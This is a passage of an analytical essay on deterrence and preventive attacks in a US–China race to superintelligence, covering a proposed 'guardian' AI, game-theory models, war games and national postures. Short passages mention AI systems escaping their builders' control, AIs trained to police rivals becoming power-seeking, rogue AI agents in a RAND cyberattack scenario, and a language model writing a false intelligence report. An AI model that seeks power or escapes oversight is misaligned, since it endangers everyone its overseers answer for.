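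In a later essay, Mazarr disputes an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that there will be a single moment at which to seize a monopoly on superintelligence or prevent one. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, through many small advances, and reports that Chinese experts so far do not seem to expect such a moment either. He would replace MAIM, which is mostly unnecessary if he is right, with promises of restraint and better protection against attack. If he is wrong, a government that has counted on gradual progress may not discover the danger until only drastic action can stop it.

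The number of targets matters less than Rehman and colleagues suggest if the project has not spread out its chips and backups. The threat is therefore most credible against a state that has not taken this precaution, but a state whose rivals might bomb its project has strong reason to take it.

### If only missiles are left

MAIM's supporters rely on the lower steps of the escalation ladder, where sabotage is deniable and kills nobody. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that such sabotage may stop being possible. An advanced AI project could use huge numbers of AIs to find and fix weaknesses in its own software, and better surveillance could make it much harder to plant a human agent inside the project. Rivals that would have chosen sabotage would then have to launch missiles or do nothing, as with Iran's hardened sites.

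Cyber defence might not improve this much, since AI also helps attackers find weaknesses. But the project closest to superintelligence would have the best AI for defence, at least for a while. Its rivals might therefore lose their milder options at about the time they became most afraid. If they foresaw this, they would have a reason to use those options early.

Hendrycks and colleagues ask states not to fortify their projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid for power. That request is workable for physical defenses such as concrete and tunnels, but much harder to apply to software. A company that left its systems easy for Chinese or American intelligence to break into would also leave them open to criminals and to terrorists, whom *Superintelligence Strategy* aims to keep away from dangerous AI. It would be hard to write a rule that barred security fixes against foreign governments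 but allowed those against thieves.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add two limits on what deterrence could achieve. First, better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary for a given level of ability, so threats against them can slow AI down but not stop it permanently. Second, the threat works only if every important government already believes in the danger. A government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will neither fear sabotage nor understand why its rival is preparing it.

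They still think deterrence deserves study, because an uncontrolled race might be just as likely to end in nuclear war, and a few years' delay would give researchers time to make AI safer.

### A guardian that its builders call defensive

Hendrycks and Khoja reject the kind of argument that would exempt a project from MAIM because its aims are peaceful. The builders of a guardian might make such an argument, since they want to prevent catastrophes and may have no wish to conquer anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. They also expect a recursion to alarm the builders' own allies, who would suffer too if the machine escaped control.

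A guardian is also the kind of project MAIM is supposed to prevent. Its task includes stopping anyone else from building a superintelligence, so it can do its job only if its owners are the sole possessors of one. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a plan the monopoly strategy. They mention a gentler variant in which an international consortium builds the superintelligence, on the model of the European physics laboratory CERN or the Baruch Plan. A consortium would frighten fewer states because it would leave fewer out, but for those still outside, a monopoly held by twenty countries could be as threatening as one held by a single country. Switching on a guardian would also be a "pivotal act", a term AI researchers use for a single drastic step by which one project stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. The paper distinguishes MAIM from such acts.

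A successful guardian would also end MAIM. It could protect its own data centres and detect preparations for sabotage, so rivals would have no means left to threaten its owners.

The training might create a further danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that states competing under a deterrence system will want AIs that favour their own side and police the other, and that training AIs to do this could make them more inclined to seek power. They are unsure how large the effect would be. But a guardian is built partly to police rivals, so outsiders could reasonably fear both that its builders would lose control of it and that they would keep control.

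MAIM does not rule out every guardian. *Superintelligence Strategy* ends by allowing for a slow recursion supervised by several powers, which would share the benefits. A guardian built by such a project, with rivals holding some of the off-switches, would exclude none of those powers. Every state able to sabotage the project would in effect have a veto over it, but MAIM would give the powers no reason to consult states too weak to sabotage anything.

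A coalition that wanted to go ahead without its rivals' consent could still insist that its AI was only for defence. Missile defences could not by themselves kill anyone, but the two superpowers agreed to limit them during the Cold War because a country that could stop its enemy's missiles would be free to use its own.

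## Estimates of the risk from frameworks, models and games

A state may have both a motive and the means to attack a guardian project and still leave it alone. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined how rapid progress towards AGI would affect peace between states and how likely a preventive attack would be. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that if it does come, it is more likely to begin with a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than with a state trying to prevent one.

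### Four things an attacker would weigh

Their framework has four variables:

1. The expected shift in power, including its size, speed and permanence.
2. How well an attack would work.
3. What the attack would cost.
4. How inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether as war or as extreme demands from a rival that has grown stronger.

The second variable corresponds to *s*, the chance that an attack stops the project, in the formula used earlier to compare sabotage with a strike. The third corresponds to *r* × *W*, the risk of war multiplied by the loss it would bring. The first and fourth together determine *d*, the chance that the finished project would lead to subjugation, which is high only if AGI would shift power greatly and the rival has hostile plans.

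In the earlier example, a strike became the best option only when *d* passed 0.6. To reach that level, a government would have to think both that AGI was likely to be decisive and that its rival was likely to abuse it. If it considered the two equally likely, it would have to put the chance of each at nearly 0.8.

According to the study, as quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), an attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries that explaining to politicians how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack, but keeping them uninformed doesn't seem wise to him either. A coalition that announced a guardian would itself be telling politicians how powerful AI might become, in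 the most alarming terms.

Some politicians already talk as if AI will be decisive. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a 2024 recommendation to Congress for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But the slogan may refer to markets and prestige as much as to conquest. Rendall and colleagues also see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence.

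### Preventing a monopoly and keeping one

The working paper of May 2025 was about "preventive war". The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds much the same from its three scenarios but refers to "preventive attacks" instead. That term is much broader, since most sabotage and some air strikes would not lead to war. Both versions call war improbable, but neither abstract says that attacks are improbable. If an act of sabotage carries a 0.02 risk of war, as in the earlier example, there could be fifty such acts for every war they caused.

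A state would plausibly fight harder to keep a monopoly than to prevent one. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and what it would lose if a rival caught up. It could use its AI to plan the attack, and its target would be weaker. A state trying to prevent a monopoly must act on a forecast, against an opponent that is ahead. The main historical case is evidence against this, since the United States did not fight to keep its atomic monopoly, but that monopoly was weak.

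For a guardian, the finding means the coalition may be more likely to attack than the states it left out. It would target any state that continued its own superintelligence project after the guardian started work. An excluded state that foresees this has one more reason to act before the guardian starts work. The danger that the coalition attacks to keep its monopoly therefore adds to the danger of a preventive attack by an excluded state.

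Karl Mueller's chapter for Kreps and colleagues helps explain why the overall risk of war might still be low. He argues that a race can cause a war only if leaders want to use force and deterrence fails. He adds that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to steal the results and put them to better use.

### Whether AGI could disarm a nuclear power

How much an excluded state could lose depends mainly on whether its nuclear weapons would still protect it. Fearon argues in his chapter in the same collection that they would. AGI could end nuclear deterrence in two ways, by letting its owner destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or by letting its owner defend against them almost perfectly, and he considers both unlikely.

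A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of bombs at about the same time. If the enemy had 100 weapons and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all of them would be about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). Raising that to 90% would take a reliability of 99.9% per weapon, which the attacker could not confirm because nobody can rehearse a real strike. Being more intelligent would not be enough, since the attacker mainly lacks information and thousands of pieces of hardware that all work.

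Fearon also cites Edward Geist of RAND, who goes further and argues from theoretical computer science that no computer could combine the sensor data needed for a perfect strike, particularly against an enemy that uses decoys. But such results usually concern the hardest versions of a problem, so one country's forces might still be easy to find.

A perfect defence looks harder still. Missiles can change course unpredictably in flight, and nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. A country that feared a perfect defence could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's territory in advance, or hide them on the seabed near enemy ports. Russia developed Poseidon, its nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it feared American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships and aircraft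 that hunt them.

If nuclear deterrence survives, wealth and conventional strength give a state surprisingly little advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has about 7% as many people as the United States, yet its few nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weak state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one. He concludes that the fear of a rival getting AGI first does not justify an intensive arms race or an attack.

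Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reaches a similar view by a different argument. He thinks swarms of tiny drones sent to block an enemy's missile launchers with small explosions would probably miss some, possibly leaving the enemy with dozens of weapons. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, is more worried about what governments will believe. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its deterrent might feel an "imperative to strike first", even if the rival could never have done it.

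Fearon's technical argument is the stronger one as long as the threatened state has time to adapt. Disconnecting a command system from outside networks might take months, but developing a new class of submarine takes many years, and he acknowledges that the speed of a country's response would depend on its politics and bureaucracy. He also accepts that some responses would be dangerous. Missiles that need no contact with their commanders after launch, for example, are safe from hackers but cannot be recalled. His only answer to the possibility of an AI that could control the minds of an enemy's leaders is to doubt that one could exist.

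If a nuclear power can resist coercion over anything it cares about enough, as Fearon argues, it can also refuse to give up its own superintelligence project. The guardian would then have to tolerate that project, sabotage it secretly or risk nuclear war. Its owners could reassure nuclear powers by promising to leave their deterrents alone, but they would then have to accept that the guardian might fail at its main task. Fearon's argument would not reassure states without nuclear weapons, with or without that promise.

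### A lead of about three months

The expected shift in power also depends on how far ahead the leader is. On public benchmarks, the best models with downloadable weights, which are Chinese, trail the best closed models by about three months. In July, Defense One (2026) quoted the American congressman Michael McCaul, whose committee had received briefings on Anthropic's models, as saying "China is three to five months behind us".

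Both figures are incomplete. Public benchmarks leave out unreleased models, and a country needs chips to run a model at scale as well as the skill to train it. Even so, the gap is evidently small. If progress stays steady, three months is too short for anyone to build a decisive advantage, which makes an attack look pointless. But in an intelligence recursion that made research ten times faster, the leader would make two and a half years of progress in those three months.

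A short lead also makes a short delay more valuable. The earlier evidence on data centres suggested that bombing one site would delay a well-prepared project by weeks or a few months. That would be useless against a rival five years ahead, but it might be enough to catch up with one three months ahead. In the RAND framework, a close race therefore makes the shift in power look smaller but an attack look more effective. The second effect could outweigh the first if leaders expected a sudden acceleration near the end. If the attack put the attacker ahead, its rival would have the same reason to attack in turn.

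Analysts disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that the worst danger comes from a long period of ambiguity before AGI, when states misjudge one another, and that a quicker and more open race could bring stability. Brundage thinks speed itself causes accidents and conflict because competitors neglect safety. Burdette and Demelash lend him some support, since they count rapid change among the variables that tempt leaders to attack. A faster race would leave fewer months for a fatal misjudgement but make each month more dangerous. Kreps's argument is weakest for an announced guardian, because the announcement would already have removed much of the ambiguity about its owners' aims.

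### Wars that start without a plan to stop AGI

RAND's estimate covers only wars that a state starts to gain or protect a position in AI. Rendall and colleagues (2026) consider war more broadly, as one of three dangers in an AI race between the United States and China. The other two are the United States losing the race and humanity losing control of the machines.

They describe several ways in which a race could lead to war without any decision to attack an AI project. Governments might hand more military decisions to machines, leaving people less time to think in a crisis. A weak state that was losing ground might automate the launch of its nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Secret cyberattacks might cripple one side's forces without its knowledge, so that both sides enter a confrontation expecting to win. Since AI is hard to measure, two governments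 could also look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions about which was stronger.

The total risk of war in a race must be higher than the risk of preventive war alone, because an excluded state too cautious to bomb a guardian might still ready its nuclear forces to launch faster as a precaution. That would make an accidental war more likely without delaying the guardian.

Rendall and colleagues do not quantify any of this. They also acknowledge that AGI could promote peace by helping to monitor arms agreements, or by letting countries make promises they could not break. Such promises would directly address the commitment problem, but unless weaker AI could also make them possible, they would come too late for a state deciding whether to attack before the AGI exists. Rendall and colleagues advise the United States to work on safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking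 a race that China has not yet fully joined.

### A game in which both sides sabotage

Some analysts have turned these judgements into games. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by acting selfishly even though both would gain by cooperating. In this model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other if they play only once.

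The following payoffs are invented but have the same structure. The American payoff comes first in each pair.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Sabotage gives the United States a higher payoff whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if China sabotages. China faces the same payoffs, so both states sabotage and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

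Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition usually helps. With the payoffs above, a player that expects its rival to answer sabotage with permanent sabotage will cooperate if it values the next round at least half as much as this one. But the next round counts for less if the race may end before then. A government that values next year at 0.9 of this year, and sees an even chance that someone will win outright before then, values the next round at only 0.45, so it would choose sabotage.

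The one-shot result depends on the penalty for sabotage being small. If retaliation or the risk of war lowers each saboteur's payoff in the table by more than 1, cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. Two nuclear powers might easily face a penalty that large for bombing but might not for a deniable cyberattack, so the game fits covert sabotage better than open strikes. The result also depends on sabotage bringing a real benefit, which is doubtful when the victim has good backups.

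### When the danger is shared

In the last version, Root adds dangers that fall on everyone, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it, and finds that these could make cooperation possible. If both countries in the example lose a further *K* unless both cooperate, sabotaging a cooperative rival yields 4 − *K*, which is less than 3 if *K* is above 1. Cooperation can then last, but sabotage is still the best response to sabotage, so the outcome depends on what each country expects of the other. A country should cooperate if it thinks the chance of its rival cooperating is greater than 1/*K*, which is about 67% if *K* is 1.5 and about 33% if *K* is 3.

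Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in 2024 that the race to superintelligence is what game theorists call a trust dilemma, and named the mistake of treating it as a prisoner's dilemma the "Manhattan trap". A government races because it thinks superintelligence would be decisive, but if it would be, a race makes both a great-power war and a loss of control more likely, which is a reason to hold back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) found something similar in a game where each country chooses between a normal and an accelerated programme. Acceleration is the better choice when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though both countries may still race. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly,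 2026) goes further and calls mutual restraint the rational choice for each state.

*K* may differ between the builders and an excluded state. The builders see the shared danger as an accident, but the excluded state may think a guardian that works perfectly is as bad as one that escapes control. Such a state would hold back only if the coalition did too, and the coalition plans to go ahead.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when two states would each choose to pause work on superintelligence. The model includes the gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, uncertainty about the technology, and *C*, the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence relative to the benefit of winning safely. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of experts.

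A simplified version shows how these combine. Suppose a state is sure to win if it races while its rival pauses, and has an even chance of winning if both pause. If the loser gets nothing, racing is better when

0.85 − 0.15*C* > 0.5,

which means when *C* is below about 2.3. If the loser would keep 30% of the prize, a mutual pause is worth 0.65 and racing pays only when *C* is below about 1.3. A catastrophe would not have to be much worse than victory is good for both to prefer a pause. But if a government put the risk at 1% instead of 15%, *C* would have to reach 49 before it gave up a winner-takes-all race. The result depends as much on whether leaders believe the surveys as on how much they dislike extinction.

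Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations. Both states may pause, both may race, or both may be willing to pause if each trusts the other. In the fourth, the leader pauses for safety and the state behind keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level, as the United States and China roughly are now. They think the perceived harm of losing control is rising, and point to polls in which 64% of Americans want no superintelligence until someone has shown it to be safe, though these polls measure the views of voters rather than leaders. They also mention that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment.

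### A catastrophe that fails to deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race already under way, in which each side decides when to deploy its AGI and the winner takes nearly everything. He finds a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect a loss from doing so.

The reason is that a shared catastrophe hurts a state whoever causes it. Let *V* be the value of winning, *I* the cost of deployment, *p* the chance of a catastrophe and *D* the damage it would do to each side. In a stripped-down version of the argument, the payoffs are:

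deploy first: (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* − *I*

let the rival deploy first: −*pD*.

The term *pD* appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect the choice. If *V* is 100, *I* is 5, *p* is 0.3 and *D* is 1,000, deploying first is worth −235 and waiting is worth −300, so deploying is the better of two terrible options. A larger *D* makes the expected result worse without changing anyone's decision, which is why the suicide region grows as the danger grows.

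This depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If the rival instead deploys with probability *q* when the first state waits, waiting is worth −300*q*, and deploying first is better only if *q* is above about 0.78. With *D* at 10,000, *q* would have to exceed about 0.98. So a greater danger does encourage restraint once each side thinks the other might hold back. Tan says that he treats the opponent's acceleration as a given, so his model describes two governments that have already stopped believing in each other's restraint.

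Tan's players can deploy or wait, but they cannot attack. If they could, *D* would no longer cancel out, because an attack can prevent the catastrophe. For a state that would otherwise wait, a 0.2 chance of stopping its rival by sabotage cuts the expected loss by 60, from 300 to 240. With *D* at 10,000, it would cut the expected loss by 600. The more a government fears a loss of control, the better sabotage looks. Tan expects that a smaller AI disaster would not persuade the racers to stop, but it might persuade an excluded state that it had to stop them.

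Of these models, only Root's lets the players attack each other. The others explain why states might rush or pause, which affects how frightened their rivals become, but they cannot give the probability of a strike.

### War games

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that a group of academics has been developing since 2019. Participants play government leaders and company executives, using cards and dice. The organisers had run 43 games by 2024. Teams often used cyberwarfare, especially for spying, and found it hard to cooperate.

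TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one session of a game in Paris with 12 players, including former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The moderator decided how dangerous the move was, so a different moderator could have produced a different risk of war from the same choices.

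Other exercises deal with related problems. In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, participants play senior officials advising an American president during a huge cyberattack that the government is struggling to trace. RAND ran it four times, with different participants each time. The culprits are rogue AI agents, but a victim of sabotage by a foreign state would have the same difficulty deciding whom to blame.

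Four runs of a game can show how officials reason and which facts they ask for, but they cannot measure how often something happens. Suppose four groups played a game about an unfinished guardian and none attacked it. Even if the groups were a fair sample of real governments, which they would not be, this result could not rule out a true attack rate as high as 53% at the usual 5% significance level.

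AI players can play a game thousands of times, which could make up for the shortage of runs. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) uses them in a game about two nuclear-armed countries with a bitter border dispute, and argues that the source of their escalation is still unknown. If they escalate because of the text they were trained on or the wording of their instructions, more runs will reveal very little about governments.

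Human players have weaknesses of their own. They risk nothing by starting an imaginary war, and they have no voters, generals or families to consider. Players of AI games also know from the rules that powerful AI is coming, which is probably the question that would divide a real cabinet most. In 1964, for example, American officials disagreed about whether China's bomb mattered, even though they had all read the same reports on it.

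## Which states could be left out and what each could do

If the United States led a guardian project, China would be the most powerful state left out, and vice versa. Russia could be left out either way, as could middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, which have money or useful technology but probably cannot build superintelligence themselves. These states differ in how they could catch up, bargain or do damage, so a project that drove one to sabotage might drive another into an alliance.

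### China, if the United States leads

A guardian run by the United States and its allies could forbid China's most advanced AI work and rule out the use of force against Taiwan. The Communist Party might then govern only as long as foreigners allowed it. In theory, no state has a stronger motive than China to stop such a project.

It is less clear that Chinese leaders see AI this way. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, considers four interpretations of Chinese policy in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He finds that the truth is a messy mixture of the four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese AI researchers as it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so. A government that mainly wants useful AI in its factories and offices would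 set a quite low value for *d*, the chance that a rival's finished project would lead to its subjugation, and might also notice the danger late.

Chinese public statements mostly treat AI as a matter of development and international rules. According to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), the official position is that AI should serve people, that its military uses should stay under human control, and that it should not be used as a weapon in bloc politics. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, told Kankan News (2026) that AGI and nuclear weapons are completely different. Peng expects AGI to underlie almost all future technology, as the internet does now, and nobody calls the internet a weapon. If Chinese leaders agree, they would see an American lead as a serious industrial setback, which few governments would risk a nuclear war to prevent.

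Both statements were replies to American talk of attacking China, though, so their writers had good reason to play down AGI's military importance. Chinese officials have not said publicly whether or when they would sabotage an American project.

American analysts have tried to fill this gap with an AI agent. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July exercise in which members of two congressional committees played the American government and an agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. China has never faced a rival about to finish a superintelligence, so its past operations may be a poor guide to what it would do then, even if such an agent reproduces its habits well.

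China has the means to get inside American projects. CSIS calls it the most prolific hacker of any state, and Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study circulated inside the Trump White House that found all the new American AI data centres vulnerable to Chinese spying. An intruder who can copy a project's files can often damage them too, so years of spying would give China ready-made options for sabotage.

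China's options for an open strike are much worse. Nearly all the Chinese missiles that can reach the American mainland are designed to carry nuclear warheads, and an American officer watching one approach could not tell whether it was aimed at a data centre, or whether its warhead was conventional. China could more easily attack the chip factories in Taiwan, but that would do little to delay a project that already had the chips it needed.

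### Copying as an alternative

China has so far relied on copying to keep up. One method is distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model huge numbers of questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. Learning from these examples takes far less computing than discovering the same abilities from scratch. AI companies routinely distil their own models. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) calls distilling somebody else's model without permission "adversarial distillation", and describes it as one way Chinese developers get round American controls on chips.

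On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one reason among several.

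If the American official is right, China's place about three months behind the leaders depends on access that American companies could try to cut off. If the other two are right, China would probably stay fairly close even without that access. China also has advantages that don't depend on copying. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's rapid construction of power stations could help it narrow the gap. Cheap electricity partly makes up for less efficient chips, because a country can run more of them.

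Distillation would be of little use against a guardian. It trains one model on another's answers, and a coalition that kept its most advanced model for its own staff would give outsiders no answers to copy. China would then have to steal the model itself.

Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* sorts possible futures partly by whether AI progress leads to superintelligence or stays limited and uneven, and whether others can easily catch up. A preventive attack makes most sense if superintelligence is possible and catching up is hard. If catching up is easy, a state can wait and copy, and if AI stays limited, a state has much less to fear.

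The earlier comparison of sabotage with a strike shows how much copying could matter. Suppose Chinese leaders put *d* at 0.7, where a strike was the better option. If they also see an even chance of copying the system in time, *d* falls to 0.35. Sabotage would then gain them 5, while a strike would lose them 2.5. If better American security cuts the chance of copying to 0.1, *d* rises to 0.63 and a strike is again slightly better.

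Security that prevents theft may therefore make an attack more likely, though the coalition could hardly leave its project unprotected for that reason. While China can still copy the project's work, it has a further reason not to attack, because an attack would lead the coalition to search for spies, and China could lose the access it was relying on.

### The United States, if China leads

Stokes's report also considers the opposite case, in which China reaches AGI first. Guancha notes that the report cites Epoch AI's estimate of an American lead of some months, but allows for a surprise Chinese breakthrough, perhaps through robotics. The report assumes that AGI is close or already exists, without predicting when or whether it will arrive, and asks what each government would have to decide in four phases. The right-hand column of this table applies the earlier evidence on preventive attacks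 to those phases.

| Phase | What an attack by the state behind could achieve |
|---|---|
| Both states are pursuing AGI | A delay, but on weak evidence and while there is still time to catch up |
| One state is on the cusp of AGI | A delay just before the balance of power shifts |
| One state has AGI and the other does not | Damage to the computers running it, whose owner may now defend them better |
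| Both states have AGI | Very little, since both already have what the attack was meant to prevent |

The temptation to attack would probably be greatest in the second phase. Stokes warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI emerges gradually or out of sight. American officials might then believe that both countries were still racing when China had already built AGI, or might attack a Chinese project that was far from success.

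Stokes also doubts that either country would dominate the world just by building AGI. The owner would have to turn the AGI into wealth, weapons or influence, and the AGI would have to do valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives. This might not always work. The report lists five ways in which AGI could shift power: through economic growth, control of information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and its effects on politics. Losing control could reduce the owner's power as easily as increase it.

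This doubt makes a strike look much less attractive. Suppose American officials think there is a 0.6 chance that China would use decisive power to subjugate the United States. If AGI were certain to bring such power, *d* would be 0.6, the value at which sabotage and a strike were equally good in the earlier example. If they think there is only a 0.5 chance that China could turn AGI into decisive power, *d* is 0.3. Sabotage then gains 4 and a strike loses 5.

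There would be less doubt about a Chinese guardian than about AGI in general. China would have built the guardian to police other countries' AI, so China would not need to find a profitable use for it first.

One of the report's nine recommendations is to rehearse a crisis in which China is pursuing AGI, so that officials can work out when and how they might intervene. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first, though American officials condemn Chinese companies for doing the same. Stokes admits that this would not be easy, because it has been decades since American intelligence agencies were organised to steal technical secrets. Others are to open diplomatic channels on AI and to develop ways of tracking how close a country is to AGI.

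An earlier RAND exercise suggests what such a rehearsal might find. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, and that estimate depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who believed the first country to get it would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures take time, but they also give officials a chance to object if they think the intelligence is wrong.

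The United States could also try to survive a Chinese lead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the country's AI industry harder to disrupt, using measures modelled on those that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. This could be enough if Stokes is right that AGI might turn into power slowly. It would be less reassuring against a guardian meant to prevent anyone else from catching up.

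### What the CNAS report said about bombing

Within two weeks of the report's publication on 27 August 2026, readers in several countries had been told that its author, Stokes, wanted to bomb China. The South China Morning Post was the first to cover it, reporting that Stokes had urged the United States to consider strikes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, kept the word "consider". A week later, Collins (2026) dropped it in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, as did the headline of WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("mad proposal", 2026). OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI hazards, attributed the idea to CNAS as a whole, although CNAS (2025) takes no institutional positions.

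Stokes discusses bombing as an option, but it is not among the nine recommendations. Wilkins quotes him as writing that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that a state in second place could sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or hacking. Stokes thought that sabotage by cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He called air strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

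At an online event on 3 September, Stokes went a little further, saying that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, as an earlier generation had worked back from the science of nuclear weapons to policy. The more cautious headlines described his position fairly, because he wants officials to study a strike in advance and they could conclude that they should never carry one out.

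The reaction in China was angry. WinFuture reports that state media likened armed attacks on civilian data centres to terrorism. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. According to the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒 (i-Media, 2026), he wanted China to respond by striking American bases and data centres in Asia and the Pacific, and targets in the United States. He also called for a larger nuclear arsenal. Hu said he did not want a war, and that only the prospect of terrible consequences would prevent one.

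Hu holds no government post, so his article is not official policy. But if Chinese leaders agree with him, *r*, the risk that a strike starts a war, and *W*, the loss in that war, are higher than in the earlier example. If *r* were 0.5 instead of 0.2, with *W* still at 100, a strike with an even chance of success would not be worthwhile at any value of *d*. William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, made a similar objection, calling it extremely reckless to attack data centres over what China might or might not do with them.

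The episode also shows how preparation can look like intent. Guancha acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a government decision. Hu argued that Stokes's background in government made the idea worth taking seriously, and Chinese military planners may agree. If the Pentagon held the exercise and Beijing found out, Beijing might conclude that Washington had already decided. Both governments were preparing for talks on AI safety at the time.

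American officials can also misread China. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model that spring to write an intelligence report. The analyst's report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle's title may exaggerate, because boarding one ship need not have led to war. But officials would have found it much harder to check a similar report that a Chinese data centre was training a superintelligence before acting on it, because they could not simply inspect it as they could a ship's cargo.

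### Russia

Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal but no AI company near the front of the field, and sanctions make it hard to buy advanced chips. It has little prospect of building a guardian on any plausible timetable. It could download the best Chinese models, but could run them only on the chips it had.

President Putin told schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world and that nobody should have a monopoly on it. The remark is slight evidence of what he would do, because he was speaking to children and long before today's systems. But it suggests he would need little persuading that a guardian was dangerous.

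Hendrycks and Khoja think that Russia might prefer a preventive war to letting a rival gain superintelligence. This is plausible, partly because Russia would struggle to use a guardian even if it stole one, whereas China could hope to copy one. Russia also owes its standing as a great power largely to its nuclear weapons, so a guardian that could neutralise them would take away most of its influence over other countries.

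The case against a Russian attack is stronger as long as Russia's nuclear weapons remain an effective deterrent. If Fearon is right that a nuclear power can adapt to new threats, Russia could survive an American or Chinese superintelligence without fighting, whereas a war to stop one would very probably destroy the country. Russia's conduct in the Ukraine war supports this case. Putin justified the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, partly as a way of heading off a future threat from NATO, the nuclear-armed, American-led alliance. Yet Russia has avoided attacking the NATO countries that arm Ukraine. The choice would look different only if Russian leaders believed that their deterrent was about to fail.

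Russia is more likely to use sabotage or threats. European governments have blamed it for arson and parcel-bomb plots since 2022, and the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* says Russia may find new ways to threaten or exploit data centres in Europe. This could put the guardian at risk if the coalition had placed part of it there. The largest American sites are harder for Russia to reach.

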